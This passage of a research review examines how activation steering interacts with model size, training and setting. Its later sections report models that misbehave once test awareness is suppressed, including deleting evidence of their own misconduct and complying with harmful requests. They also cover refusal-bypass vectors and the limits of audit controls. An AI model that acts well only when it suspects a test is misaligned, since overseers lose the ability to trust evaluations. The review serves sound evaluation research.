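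| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in score | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models more than made up the loss, so their scores rose slightly, while the three larger ones recovered less than half of it. Gupta and colleagues also found this trend in OPT, a second model family.

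Part of the explanation is a correction that small models make even when intact. In the four smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does, because other heads then lower the score of the name the model already favours. When the retrieval heads are removed, these other heads lower the score by less, which offsets part of the loss. The correction amounted to about 25% of the final score at 410M and 5% at 12B, so the larger model could compensate much less in this way.

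Larger models still respond to the damage. Preventing selected backup heads in the 12B model from adjusting increased the fall in score from 0.58 to 0.88. Those adjustments had offset only part of the loss.

These results count against the idea that larger models tolerate steering because they repair themselves better. However, the results come from a single name-retrieval task, which is a narrow basis for a general rule even with prompts built from 30 templates, and removing an attention head is different from adding a steering vector. Strong self-repair might even help small models withstand directional ablation, which did them little harm in Dang and Ngo's tests.

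### Steering resistance

Active correction shows the opposite trend. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered 38 practical questions. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began its answer with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, even though the steering stayed on throughout.

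The experiment used features from sparse autoencoders to steer five models, at one layer and on every generated token. A judge model split each answer into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% of all its answers the last attempt scored higher than the first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters and at least 4,500 answers each, restarted in no more than 1.2% of answers and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

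For each feature in each model, McKenzie and colleagues searched for the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points. This largely removes differences in how sensitive the models are to steering. Passive damping also can't easily explain the gap in restarts, because a model that damps the steering more receives stronger steering.

The researchers then looked for features linked to the restarts by comparing the 70B model's activations on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 candidates. Setting these to zero during steering cut the share of answers with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce either share.

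About half of the 26 features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. A check on 20 new questions also provides only weak evidence, because the fall in successful corrections from 5.0% to 3.8% was a drop from 12 answers to 9, out of about 240 in each condition. The features probably contribute to restarts, but most restarts occur without them.

When the 70B model continued the openings of off-topic answers without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. In a matched comparison with steering on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

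The second experiment tested whether on-topic text also explains why the model stays on topic after it restarts. The researchers scored steered continuations in 447 cases:

| Text before the scored continuation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which says outright that the earlier topic was a mistake, or from internal processes that the correction triggers, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

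The link to size is suggestive at best. Only one model explicitly restarted its answers at a substantial rate, and it differs from the others in training as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues also steered it 41% of the way through the network, where they got better results, compared with about 60% for the three smallest models. Steering earlier leaves more layers to respond. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so a small model that gradually drifted back to the question would score zero. The team tried a broader judge, but it overrated gradual recoveries compared with human ratings.

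Instructing the models to stop and get back on track after going off topic made the difference between them larger. It raised the 70B model's restart rate to 31.7% and had smaller effects in smaller models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

Research on faulty reasoning independently supports the idea that active correction improves with model size. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports tests that planted errors in a model's written reasoning and measured how well the model still performed. For mathematical errors, the robustness score rose by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in parameters. For superfluous steps, it rose by only 0.006, because small models already handled them almost perfectly. The tests did not edit activations, so they measure only recovery from bad text.

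Explicit recovery, in which a model writes a correction, can't explain why the larger models in Vu and Nguyen's experiment wrote coherent text at every rotation angle. Such recovery is rare even at 70B parameters, and a model must remain coherent to write a correction. Passive damping in later layers is the more plausible source of tolerance, but the evidence that it depends on model size comes mainly from five models and an edit at the first layer.

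The two forms of recovery, passive damping and active correction, need different tests. A multiple-choice question scored on the probability of one letter can detect only passive damping. A long answer can contain both, but a single score from a judge won't distinguish an answer that stayed on topic from one that strayed and returned. To measure active correction alone, researchers could give the same off-topic openings to several sizes of model from one family and have each continue them without steering.

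## Model family and training as rivals to size

Developers usually train small language models on far more text per parameter than large ones, and often train them to imitate a larger model. When a 1B model breaks down under an activation edit that an 8B model tolerates, the cause could therefore be its training rather than its size.

### How developers make small models

The table covers the model families in the rotation experiments. The Qwen2.5 rows are based on the assumption that models of every size were trained on the family's full set of 18 trillion tokens.

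| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Distilled or pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 18T | 11,700 | None reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1B | 18T | 5,800 | None reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6B | 18T | 2,400 | None reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.7B | 18T | 1,200 | None reported |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2B | Up to 9T | 7,300 | Both |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | Up to 9T | 2,800 | Both |
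| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | About 15T | 1,900 | None reported |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | About 15T | 210 | None reported |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6B | 2T | 760 | Distilled |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2B | 8T | 870 | Distilled |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27.2B | 13T | 480 | Neither |

The assumption about Qwen2.5 may be wrong, since the amount of training data varied with model size in the previous generation. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the larger dense models on about 7 trillion.

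A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed compute budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the 405B Llama model as roughly optimal for its compute budget, at 39 tokens per parameter, and states that Meta trained the smaller models for much longer. Training a small model this way takes more compute than its quality alone would justify, but the model needs little compute to run.

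Distillation trains a small "student" model on the predictions of a larger "teacher". Ordinary training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. A distilled model instead learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, by minimizing

$$L = -\left(t_1 \log s_1 + t_2 \log s_2 + \dots + t_V \log s_V\right),$$

where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $i$ of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, after the same text. Each training token then carries more information. In a test that *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with distillation and 60.3 without it. A token count therefore means something different for a distilled model than for one trained from scratch.

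Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that the company made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, removing parts of the network and adjusting the remaining weights. Meta then distilled them from the 8B and 70B models to recover the lost performance. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists up to 9 trillion training tokens, which probably doesn't include the 15 trillion used to train the 8B model before the pruning. The 1B, 3B and 8B models therefore differ in training method as well as size, since only the 8B model was trained on text in the ordinary way.

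### The overtraining hypothesis

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that long training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in training and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but did about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks afterwards.

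They then trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. For noise of a fixed size, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens. Perplexity after the noise fell at first, because the gains from further training outweighed this growing sensitivity, and then rose once the sensitivity outweighed the gains. With stronger noise, it began to rise after fewer training tokens.

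OLMo-7B showed no such decline when fine-tuned from checkpoints pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500, so the larger model may not have reached its turning point. If so, small models would be fragile because developers train them further past that point.

Research on quantization, which rounds a trained model's weights to fewer bits, initially supported this view. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the resulting increase in loss follows

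$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters, $P$ the number of bits, and the other symbols are positive constants. If the two exponents $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ are equal, the damage at a given precision depends only on tokens per parameter. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) suggests a reason. Weights fluctuate a lot early in training, so the model has to work despite such changes, but later they settle into a narrow range and rounding can push them out of it.

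More recent work attributes much of the effect to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds, so a checkpoint trained on more tokens tends to have a lower learning rate too. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, separated the effects of token count and learning rate using SmolLM3, a 3B model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. Quantization damage stayed fairly level during that period and rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

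Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate at several points. The damage was about the same whether the decay came after roughly 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. When they repeated part of the *Scaling Laws for Precision* experiment with a constant learning rate followed by a decay, damage still grew slowly with training in a 70-million-parameter model but stayed level in a 160-million-parameter model. Token count may therefore matter somewhat in the smallest models.

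Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern when they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and the 8B model Apertus, this sensitivity was flat until the learning rate fell, then rose sharply. They acknowledge that the evidence for a causal link is correlational. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides similar evidence. Among 60-million-parameter models all trained on 192 billion tokens, those with a higher peak learning rate were less sensitive to the weight changes from fine-tuning.

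Springer's team lowered the learning rate to zero in all its small models, so a difference in the final rate can't explain its results. But the team lowered the rate gradually, on a schedule that stretched with the length of training, so the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. Tokens per parameter is therefore at best a rough guide to how fragile a model's weights are.

### Disturbed weights and disturbed activations

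None of these experiments edited activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Adding noise $E$ to the weights and adding a push $\delta$ to the activation give different errors:

$$(W+E)\,x = Wx + Ex, \qquad W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta.$$

If training doubles every entry of $W$, the error $Ex$ from weight noise $E$ becomes half as large relative to the normal output $Wx$. The error $W\delta$ from a steering vector $\delta$ doubles along with the output, so its relative size stays the same. The layer now tolerates weight noise better, but its tolerance of steering hasn't changed. Weight noise also alters the computation at every layer, while steering at one layer leaves all the weights intact.

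The two kinds of sensitivity may change in opposite directions. Janiak and colleagues found that the flat stretches in OLMo's response to small activation changes became clearer during training, which suggests that longer training makes a model more tolerant of small edits.

The steering results are mixed. Among the six Llama and Qwen2.5 models that Dang and Ngo rotated, tokens per parameter predicts the loss in mathematics about as well as size does, which is unsurprising because the smaller models in each family have more tokens per parameter. Gemma-2 is a useful exception because its 2B and 9B models have similar ratios and Google distilled both. Both collapsed under full rotation, which fits the idea that size alone makes little difference. But their collapse contradicts the overtraining hypothesis, because they have the fewest tokens per parameter of the eight models.

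Jeong's emotion steering results fit the hypothesis better. Gemma-2-2B, trained on 760 tokens per parameter, stayed coherent. Llama-3.2-3B, at 2,800, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 11,700, broke down, as did Gemma-3 1B, at about 2,000 (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). But these are only four models from three developers, and many other differences between them could produce the same ordering.

### Differences between families of similar size

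Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that methods developed on one or two models often failed on others. Their baseline was each model's accuracy when given five worked examples. Even with the best settings for each case, function vectors reached half the baseline accuracy in only 76% of combinations of model and task. Task vectors reached 90% of the baseline accuracy in only 35% of combinations.

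The clearest comparison between models of similar size uses DoLa, a method for making answers more truthful. DoLa uses the logit lens to read token probabilities from an earlier layer, then favours tokens whose probability has risen by the last layer. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the score from 0.41 to 0.52 in the 7B model of the first Llama generation and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Pythia-6.9B. It had almost no effect in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and it lowered the score of Qwen2 7B from 0.58 to 0.51. These results show how much models of similar size differ internally, but they don't measure tolerance of activation interventions, because DoLa changes only the output probabilities.

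Da Silva and colleagues speculate that the number of training tokens explains some of the variation, but token count is unlikely to explain all of it. The two models that benefited are old and were trained on relatively little text, which fits the speculation. However, DoLa needs correct answers to gain probability gradually across layers. In OLMo, both correct and incorrect answers already rose abruptly in probability at the same late layer after 100 billion training tokens, which is less text than either of the two models that benefited had seen.

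In Gemma-2-9B's early layers, the logit lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1. The paper links the model's unusual behaviour to distillation. Tied embeddings are another possible cause. An early activation still resembles the embedding of the input token, so reading it with the shared matrix may return that token.

### The behaviour being steered

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset used to build the vector, not of the model. They built vectors from 40 datasets of two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism or willingness to be corrected. For each dataset, they added the vector at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and, at each multiplier, averaged the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They measured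 steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven averages.

Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 on ordinary prompts and 0.59 when added instructions pushed the model towards or away from the trait. Steering was unreliable even within a dataset, and in several datasets it moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half the questions.

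A rank correlation between two models shows that the behaviours easiest to steer in one tend to be easiest in the other. The models may still differ in how steerable they are overall, because the correlation would stay the same if every slope in one model were ten times as large. The finding is therefore compatible with a strong effect of size or training, and it is another reason to compare model sizes on several behaviours.

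*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, across model families, steering worked better when the activations for the two sets of contrasting prompts were further apart, even after controlling for major confounders. This separation depends on both the dataset and how the model represents it. She, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* that this separation increases during training, so two models of the same size could respond differently to steering with the same dataset because one had trained for longer.

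### Steerability during and after training

Studies that follow a single model through training hold size constant. She et al. steered checkpoints of CrystalCoder towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable even later.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found effects much earlier in training. Of the vectors computed for four personas at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, some worked after only 0.22% of training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished chat model. The timing varied by persona, and humour had barely become steerable by the end of training.

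Different units for steering strength may explain part of the disagreement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the strength relative to the activation norm, because norms changed substantially during training, while She and colleagues used a fixed factor of 40 at ten layers. They also used different models, behaviours and ways of computing the steering vector. Neither result shows whether tolerance changes during training. Moskvoretskii's team, for example, chose one strength per persona that kept the text coherent and used it at every checkpoint.

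Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can matter as much as anything before it. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) applied one honesty-steering method to versions of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of post-training. In the branch that produces the chat model, the steering score fell from 1.8 after training on example answers to 0.6 after training on human preferences, and the final model scored 0.3. The final model in the reasoning branch scored 6.4, about 21 times as high as the chat model of the same size. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that preference training weakened steering towards the evil and sycophantic personas.

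### Separating size from training

To separate the effect of size from those of model family and training, researchers need models of several sizes trained on the same data, with checkpoints saved during training. The Pythia models meet these conditions, but the finished models differ in training tokens per parameter as well as in size. All of them saw about 300 billion tokens, which is 300 per parameter for the 1B model and 43 for the 6.9B model. The 1B checkpoint at 43 billion tokens has the same ratio as the finished 6.9B model, so comparing those two removes this difference.

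To test whether larger models are more robust because they have learned more, researchers could compare the finished 1B model with an early 6.9B checkpoint that has the same loss. If the 6.9B checkpoint still tolerates stronger edits, its size or shape probably matters in itself. If the two tolerate the same edits, the finished 6.9B model is probably more robust because it has learned more.

Both comparisons pair a finished model with an unfinished one whose learning rate is still high. Catalan-Tatjer's results suggest fixing this by training each early checkpoint briefly while lowering its learning rate. The two models should also have the same post-training, or none.

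OLMo 2, with 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B models trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens, would extend the test to newer models. For the final versions of the three larger models, the developers averaged the weights of several training runs, but the final 1B model comes from a single run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that such averaging reduces quantization damage, so it might also affect tolerance of steering. Using single-run checkpoints at every size would remove this difference.

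No published study appears to have made this comparison for steering tolerance. Billa steered five sizes of Pythia but did not report damage by size. Janiak and colleagues followed two sizes of OLMo through training, but they replaced single activations instead of steering. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used the closest design, with checkpoints from all four sizes of OLMo 2, but they disturbed the weights instead of the activations.

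A test on existing models would take less compute. Google distilled both the 4B and the 12B Gemma 3 models and trained them on 4 and 12 trillion tokens respectively, or about 1,000 tokens per parameter for each. If the 4B model still lost coherence at a lower relative strength than the 12B model, overtraining and distillation would be unlikely explanations.

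## What small-model results say about frontier systems

Researchers outside the large AI companies can edit activations only in models whose weights they can download, and most of their published experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The most capable systems are probably far larger. How well a small-model result applies to them depends on the kind of claim.

### Four kinds of claim

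A steering study on a 3B model can support claims that a direction for some trait exists, that steering works at a certain layer and strength, that the side effects are a certain size, or that an intervention fails.

The small-model finding most likely to hold in frontier systems is that a trait has a direction in the model's activations. One working vector is enough to show this, and large and small models learn from similar text with similar networks, so a trait that has a direction in one probably has a direction in the other. But steering along that direction may affect safety differently in different models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered open reasoning models towards or away from treating a task as a test. Steering towards test awareness made them carry out more harmful hypothetical tasks. On tasks with real data,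 the effect differed between models, and in Qwen3 steering away from test awareness doubled harmful execution. A team that had studied only one of these models could easily have predicted the wrong sign for the effect in another.

Layer and strength settings carry over worst, since even a relative strength that is mild in one model can be excessive in another.

The pattern of side effects may carry over better than their size. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$ in activation space, and pushing a model towards word $s$ should change the score of word $w$ in proportion to

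$$\frac{v_w^{\top} v_s}{\|v_s\|}.$$

The paper finds that these vectors agree between models approximately up to a rotation. Rotations preserve angles, so a push towards the same word should raise and lower roughly the same other words in each model. But the formula is linear, so it can't predict how strong a push makes text collapse.

A failed intervention on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. The researchers tried only certain vectors, layers and strengths, and the small model may have lost coherence before the intervention was strong enough to work. This matters especially for safety research, because many reassuring results come from interventions that failed to change a model's behavior. If researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and it still behaves well, the model may be well behaved, or the suppression may have been too weak.

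### What the proposed causes predict

If one cause explained why small models tolerate interventions poorly, researchers could extrapolate from it. The proposed causes disagree about what should happen in a much larger model that receives an edit of the same relative strength:

| Proposed cause | Steering effect in a much larger model | Damage in a much larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of activation norms | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
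| Superposition | Unchanged or larger | Lower, if active features grow more slowly than width |
| Anisotropy | Depends on the shared mean, with no clear size trend | Same |
| Passive damping in later layers | Weak at first, then a sudden jump | Low at first, then a sudden jump |
| Active correction | Fades during long answers | Lower in long answers |
| Training | Could go either way | Could go either way |

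Superposition and passive damping give the clearest conflict. Llama-3.2-3B is 3,072 dimensions wide and the 70B Llama models are 8,192 wide. If both have the same number of active features, the interference formula $c\sqrt{k/d}$ implies that an equal push disturbs unrelated features in the larger model by

$$\sqrt{\frac{3{,}072}{8{,}192}} \approx 61\%$$

as much. Steering should then be cleaner. But if damping forces researchers to double the strength to get the same effect, the disturbance rises to 122% of its size in the small model. The advantage survives only if later layers also damp the unrelated changes, and the experiments on stable regions don't establish that.

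The two causes also call for different precautions. If steering becomes cleaner as models get larger, a strength that a 3B model tolerates should be a cautious choice for a 70B model. But if larger models respond abruptly, a strength that looks safe may be just below one that ruins the output, so researchers would need to increase the strength in small steps when testing.

### Moving a vector to a larger model

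Transfer experiments test existence directly. Researchers run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map from the small model's activations to the large one's, $h_L \approx W h_S + b$. They then convert a steering vector $v$ from the small model into $Wv$ and scale the result. The offset $b$ drops out because a steering vector is a difference between activations:

$$(W(h_S+v)+b) - (W h_S + b) = Wv.$$

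In strongly anisotropic models, the offset could be large, and the edit would then include a constant shift unrelated to the trait. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) omits the offset for this reason. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which moves vectors from smaller to larger models of one family, includes the offset in its formula.

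The largest jump in size comes from *VERS* (2026), which found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that reduces the paragraphs of self-doubt in a model's written reasoning. When mapped to larger Qwen3 models, the direction had the same effect and shortened the reasoning in every model tested. The largest has 235 billion parameters, about 22 billion of them active for any one token. The researchers still had to tune the strength for each model.

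The ability to interpret activations transferred less well to larger models. *VERS* also trained a tool on the 1.7B model to describe activations in words and then rebuild them from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33% to 39% in the 8B and 30B models. The descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger models, so a small model may be more useful for finding a direction than for interpreting a larger model's activations.

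In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour closer to safety, in which a model refuses a harmful request in words but still calls a software tool that carries it out. They computed directions linked to such calls in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and mapped them to larger siblings of 14, 27 and 70 billion, fitting the maps on harmless inputs only. In one example, Ministral-3-14B refused to screen out job applicants from public schools and poor neighbourhoods. When steered with a direction from either itself or its 8B sibling, it proposed the tool call that would screen them out.

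The best layer did not stay at a fixed relative depth. Bonás and colleagues chose it separately for each model, by how well a simple classifier could predict unsafe calls:

| Model pair | Layer in smaller model | Layer in larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 18 of 32 | 40 of 64 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 21 of 34 | 20 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 26 of 32 | 78 of 80 |

Matching layers by relative depth can make a steering vector fail to transfer. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) moved a refusal-steering vector from Llama-3.2-1B to larger Llama models and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. With a learned correspondence between layers, the 3B model complied 89% of the time and the 8B model 84%. When layers were matched by relative depth instead, both complied about 2% of the time. Even with the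 learned correspondence, the same vector worked much less well in another model family, where compliance was 20% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 29% for Qwen2.5-3B and varied widely between runs.

Some steering directions barely transfer between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B between languages. The model's own vectors reached 31% accuracy for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, while vectors mapped from Gemma-2-9B reached 1% and 2%. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in training text. This test mapped vectors from a larger model to a smaller one, but a map fitted on ordinary text could also miss a rare concept when going from small to large.

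Another approach aims to transfer behavioural directions between model families. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages a behavioural direction over several source models and rebuilds it in a new model from that model's activations on a set of reference texts. This requires no examples of the behaviour from the new model.

All these methods need activations from the larger model, so outsiders can't use them to steer a closed model. Researchers who have those activations can usually compute a vector from them directly, so transfer is most useful when a well-trained large model misbehaves too rarely to supply examples.

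### From chat to agents and reasoning models

A vector can also fail to transfer between settings within one model. Pinto steered models towards refusal ("induce") or away from it ("bypass"), both in chat and when they acted as agents using tools over several steps. The table gives the steering strength needed to produce half the full effect, in each model's own raw units.

| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent as share of chat |
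|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

In four of the six comparisons, agents needed a clearly weaker intervention than chat did. Bypassing refusal in Qwen2.5-7B took nearly three times as much strength in chat as in the agent. A strength that is safe in chat could therefore be more than an agent tolerates. Llama needed a stronger intervention as an agent, although that difference was no longer clear in a stricter analysis.

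How well steering works also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned vectors for writing styles in one setting and applied them to summaries and emails. In both models tested, steering towards second-person narration or sections with headings worked much less well on the new tasks, while steering towards the style of a tweet had a stronger effect.

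Training a model to reason can remove the effect of steering without changing the model's size. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates. As the coefficient moved from +5 to −5, the share of answers that showed the bias rose from 31% to 69%, and all of the output stayed coherent. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to imitate a reasoning model, the share changed by only about 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

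A simple classifier could still detect the bias distinction in the reasoning model's activations, so the information was present, but this intervention didn't control the behaviour. Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out that stronger calibration or edits at several layers could control it. The long reasoning before each answer may also have given the model time to recover, as in the experiments on steering resistance. Frontier systems now commonly reason at length and use tools, so results from short chat answers would be a poor guide to them even if the models were the same size.

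### Steering inside Anthropic's models

Anthropic has steered its own models before release to check whether they behave well only because they recognize a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, including one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as undergoing testing and the second describes an ordinary conversation. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token.

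The main test had 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of cases it wrote that it might be in a test. All 14 vectors made these remarks less frequent, and some also caused misbehaviour, in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of cases without steering.

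Ten random autoencoder features of equal length caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence against the idea that any strong intervention makes the model misbehave. However, Anthropic matched lengths only for the ten feature vectors, not for the vectors built from pairs of prompts, so the random features are a weaker control for the prompt-pair vectors.

Some of the misbehaviour could still result from damage caused by steering. In one steered transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have degraded its reasoning somewhat. Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts. It also had to use a lower strength in long, multi-turn audits to avoid degrading the model.

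The effect depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. The effect also depended on training, since an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, presumably the same size, misbehaved significantly more under the same kind of steering. So even a developer that knows a model's exact size can't assume a steering result will hold for the next version.

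The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, used a more uniform method that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic computed a vector at every layer for each of four pairs of contrasting conditions. It scaled each set of vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average activation norm in the middle layer, then steered all layers at once with a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest at which the model produced negligible garbled or otherwise odd output.

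The highest strength Jeong used was half that figure, 0.05 on every layer, and it destroyed the coherence of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. The frontier model may therefore tolerate more. But the comparison is rough because the vectors differ, Anthropic's scaling did not give every layer the same relative strength, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how many layers the model has.

Steering with one of the four vectors, the contrast between testing and conversation, had a clear effect in automated audits. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with users who sought harm or with harmful instructions. It still misbehaved less often than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Its scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change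 significantly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its knowledge and that steering left at least this ability intact.

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test with real users, and the audits would not exaggerate its safety.

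The reassuring blackmail result is hard to interpret because the suppression was incomplete. Anthropic checked for unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering nearly eliminated spoken suspicion, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly large share of transcripts. The test may overstate this remainder. It examined 50 tokens per transcript and counted a single positive description as awareness. If the oracle were wrong on 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would flag

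$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of transcripts with no awareness at all. Either way, the result doesn't show how the model behaves when it is unaware of the test.

### How strong the controls are

Random-noise vectors are easy to obtain but may be too weak a baseline. In a discussion of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a vector representing being evaluated raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 42, while a random vector of the same strength raised it only to 24. Noise may have little effect because it doesn't match anything the model represents.

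For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a better control: vectors built from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. In the audits, these vectors had substantially smaller effects than the testing vector. But according to gentic.news, when a team at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a replication on GLM-5, an open model, vectors from unrelated pairs changed the rate of blackmail as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. A change in behaviour after steering may therefore have nothing to do with the concept the vector is named after.

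A handful of controls can't rule this out by ranking alone. Suppose that none of the vectors is special and each is equally likely to have the largest effect. If researchers test four vectors of interest and $n$ controls, the chance that one of the four comes first is

$$\frac{4}{4+n}.$$

With ten controls that is 29%, and bringing it down to 5% takes 76. Fewer are enough if the real vector's effect lies far outside the range of the controls, but researchers need enough controls to know that range.

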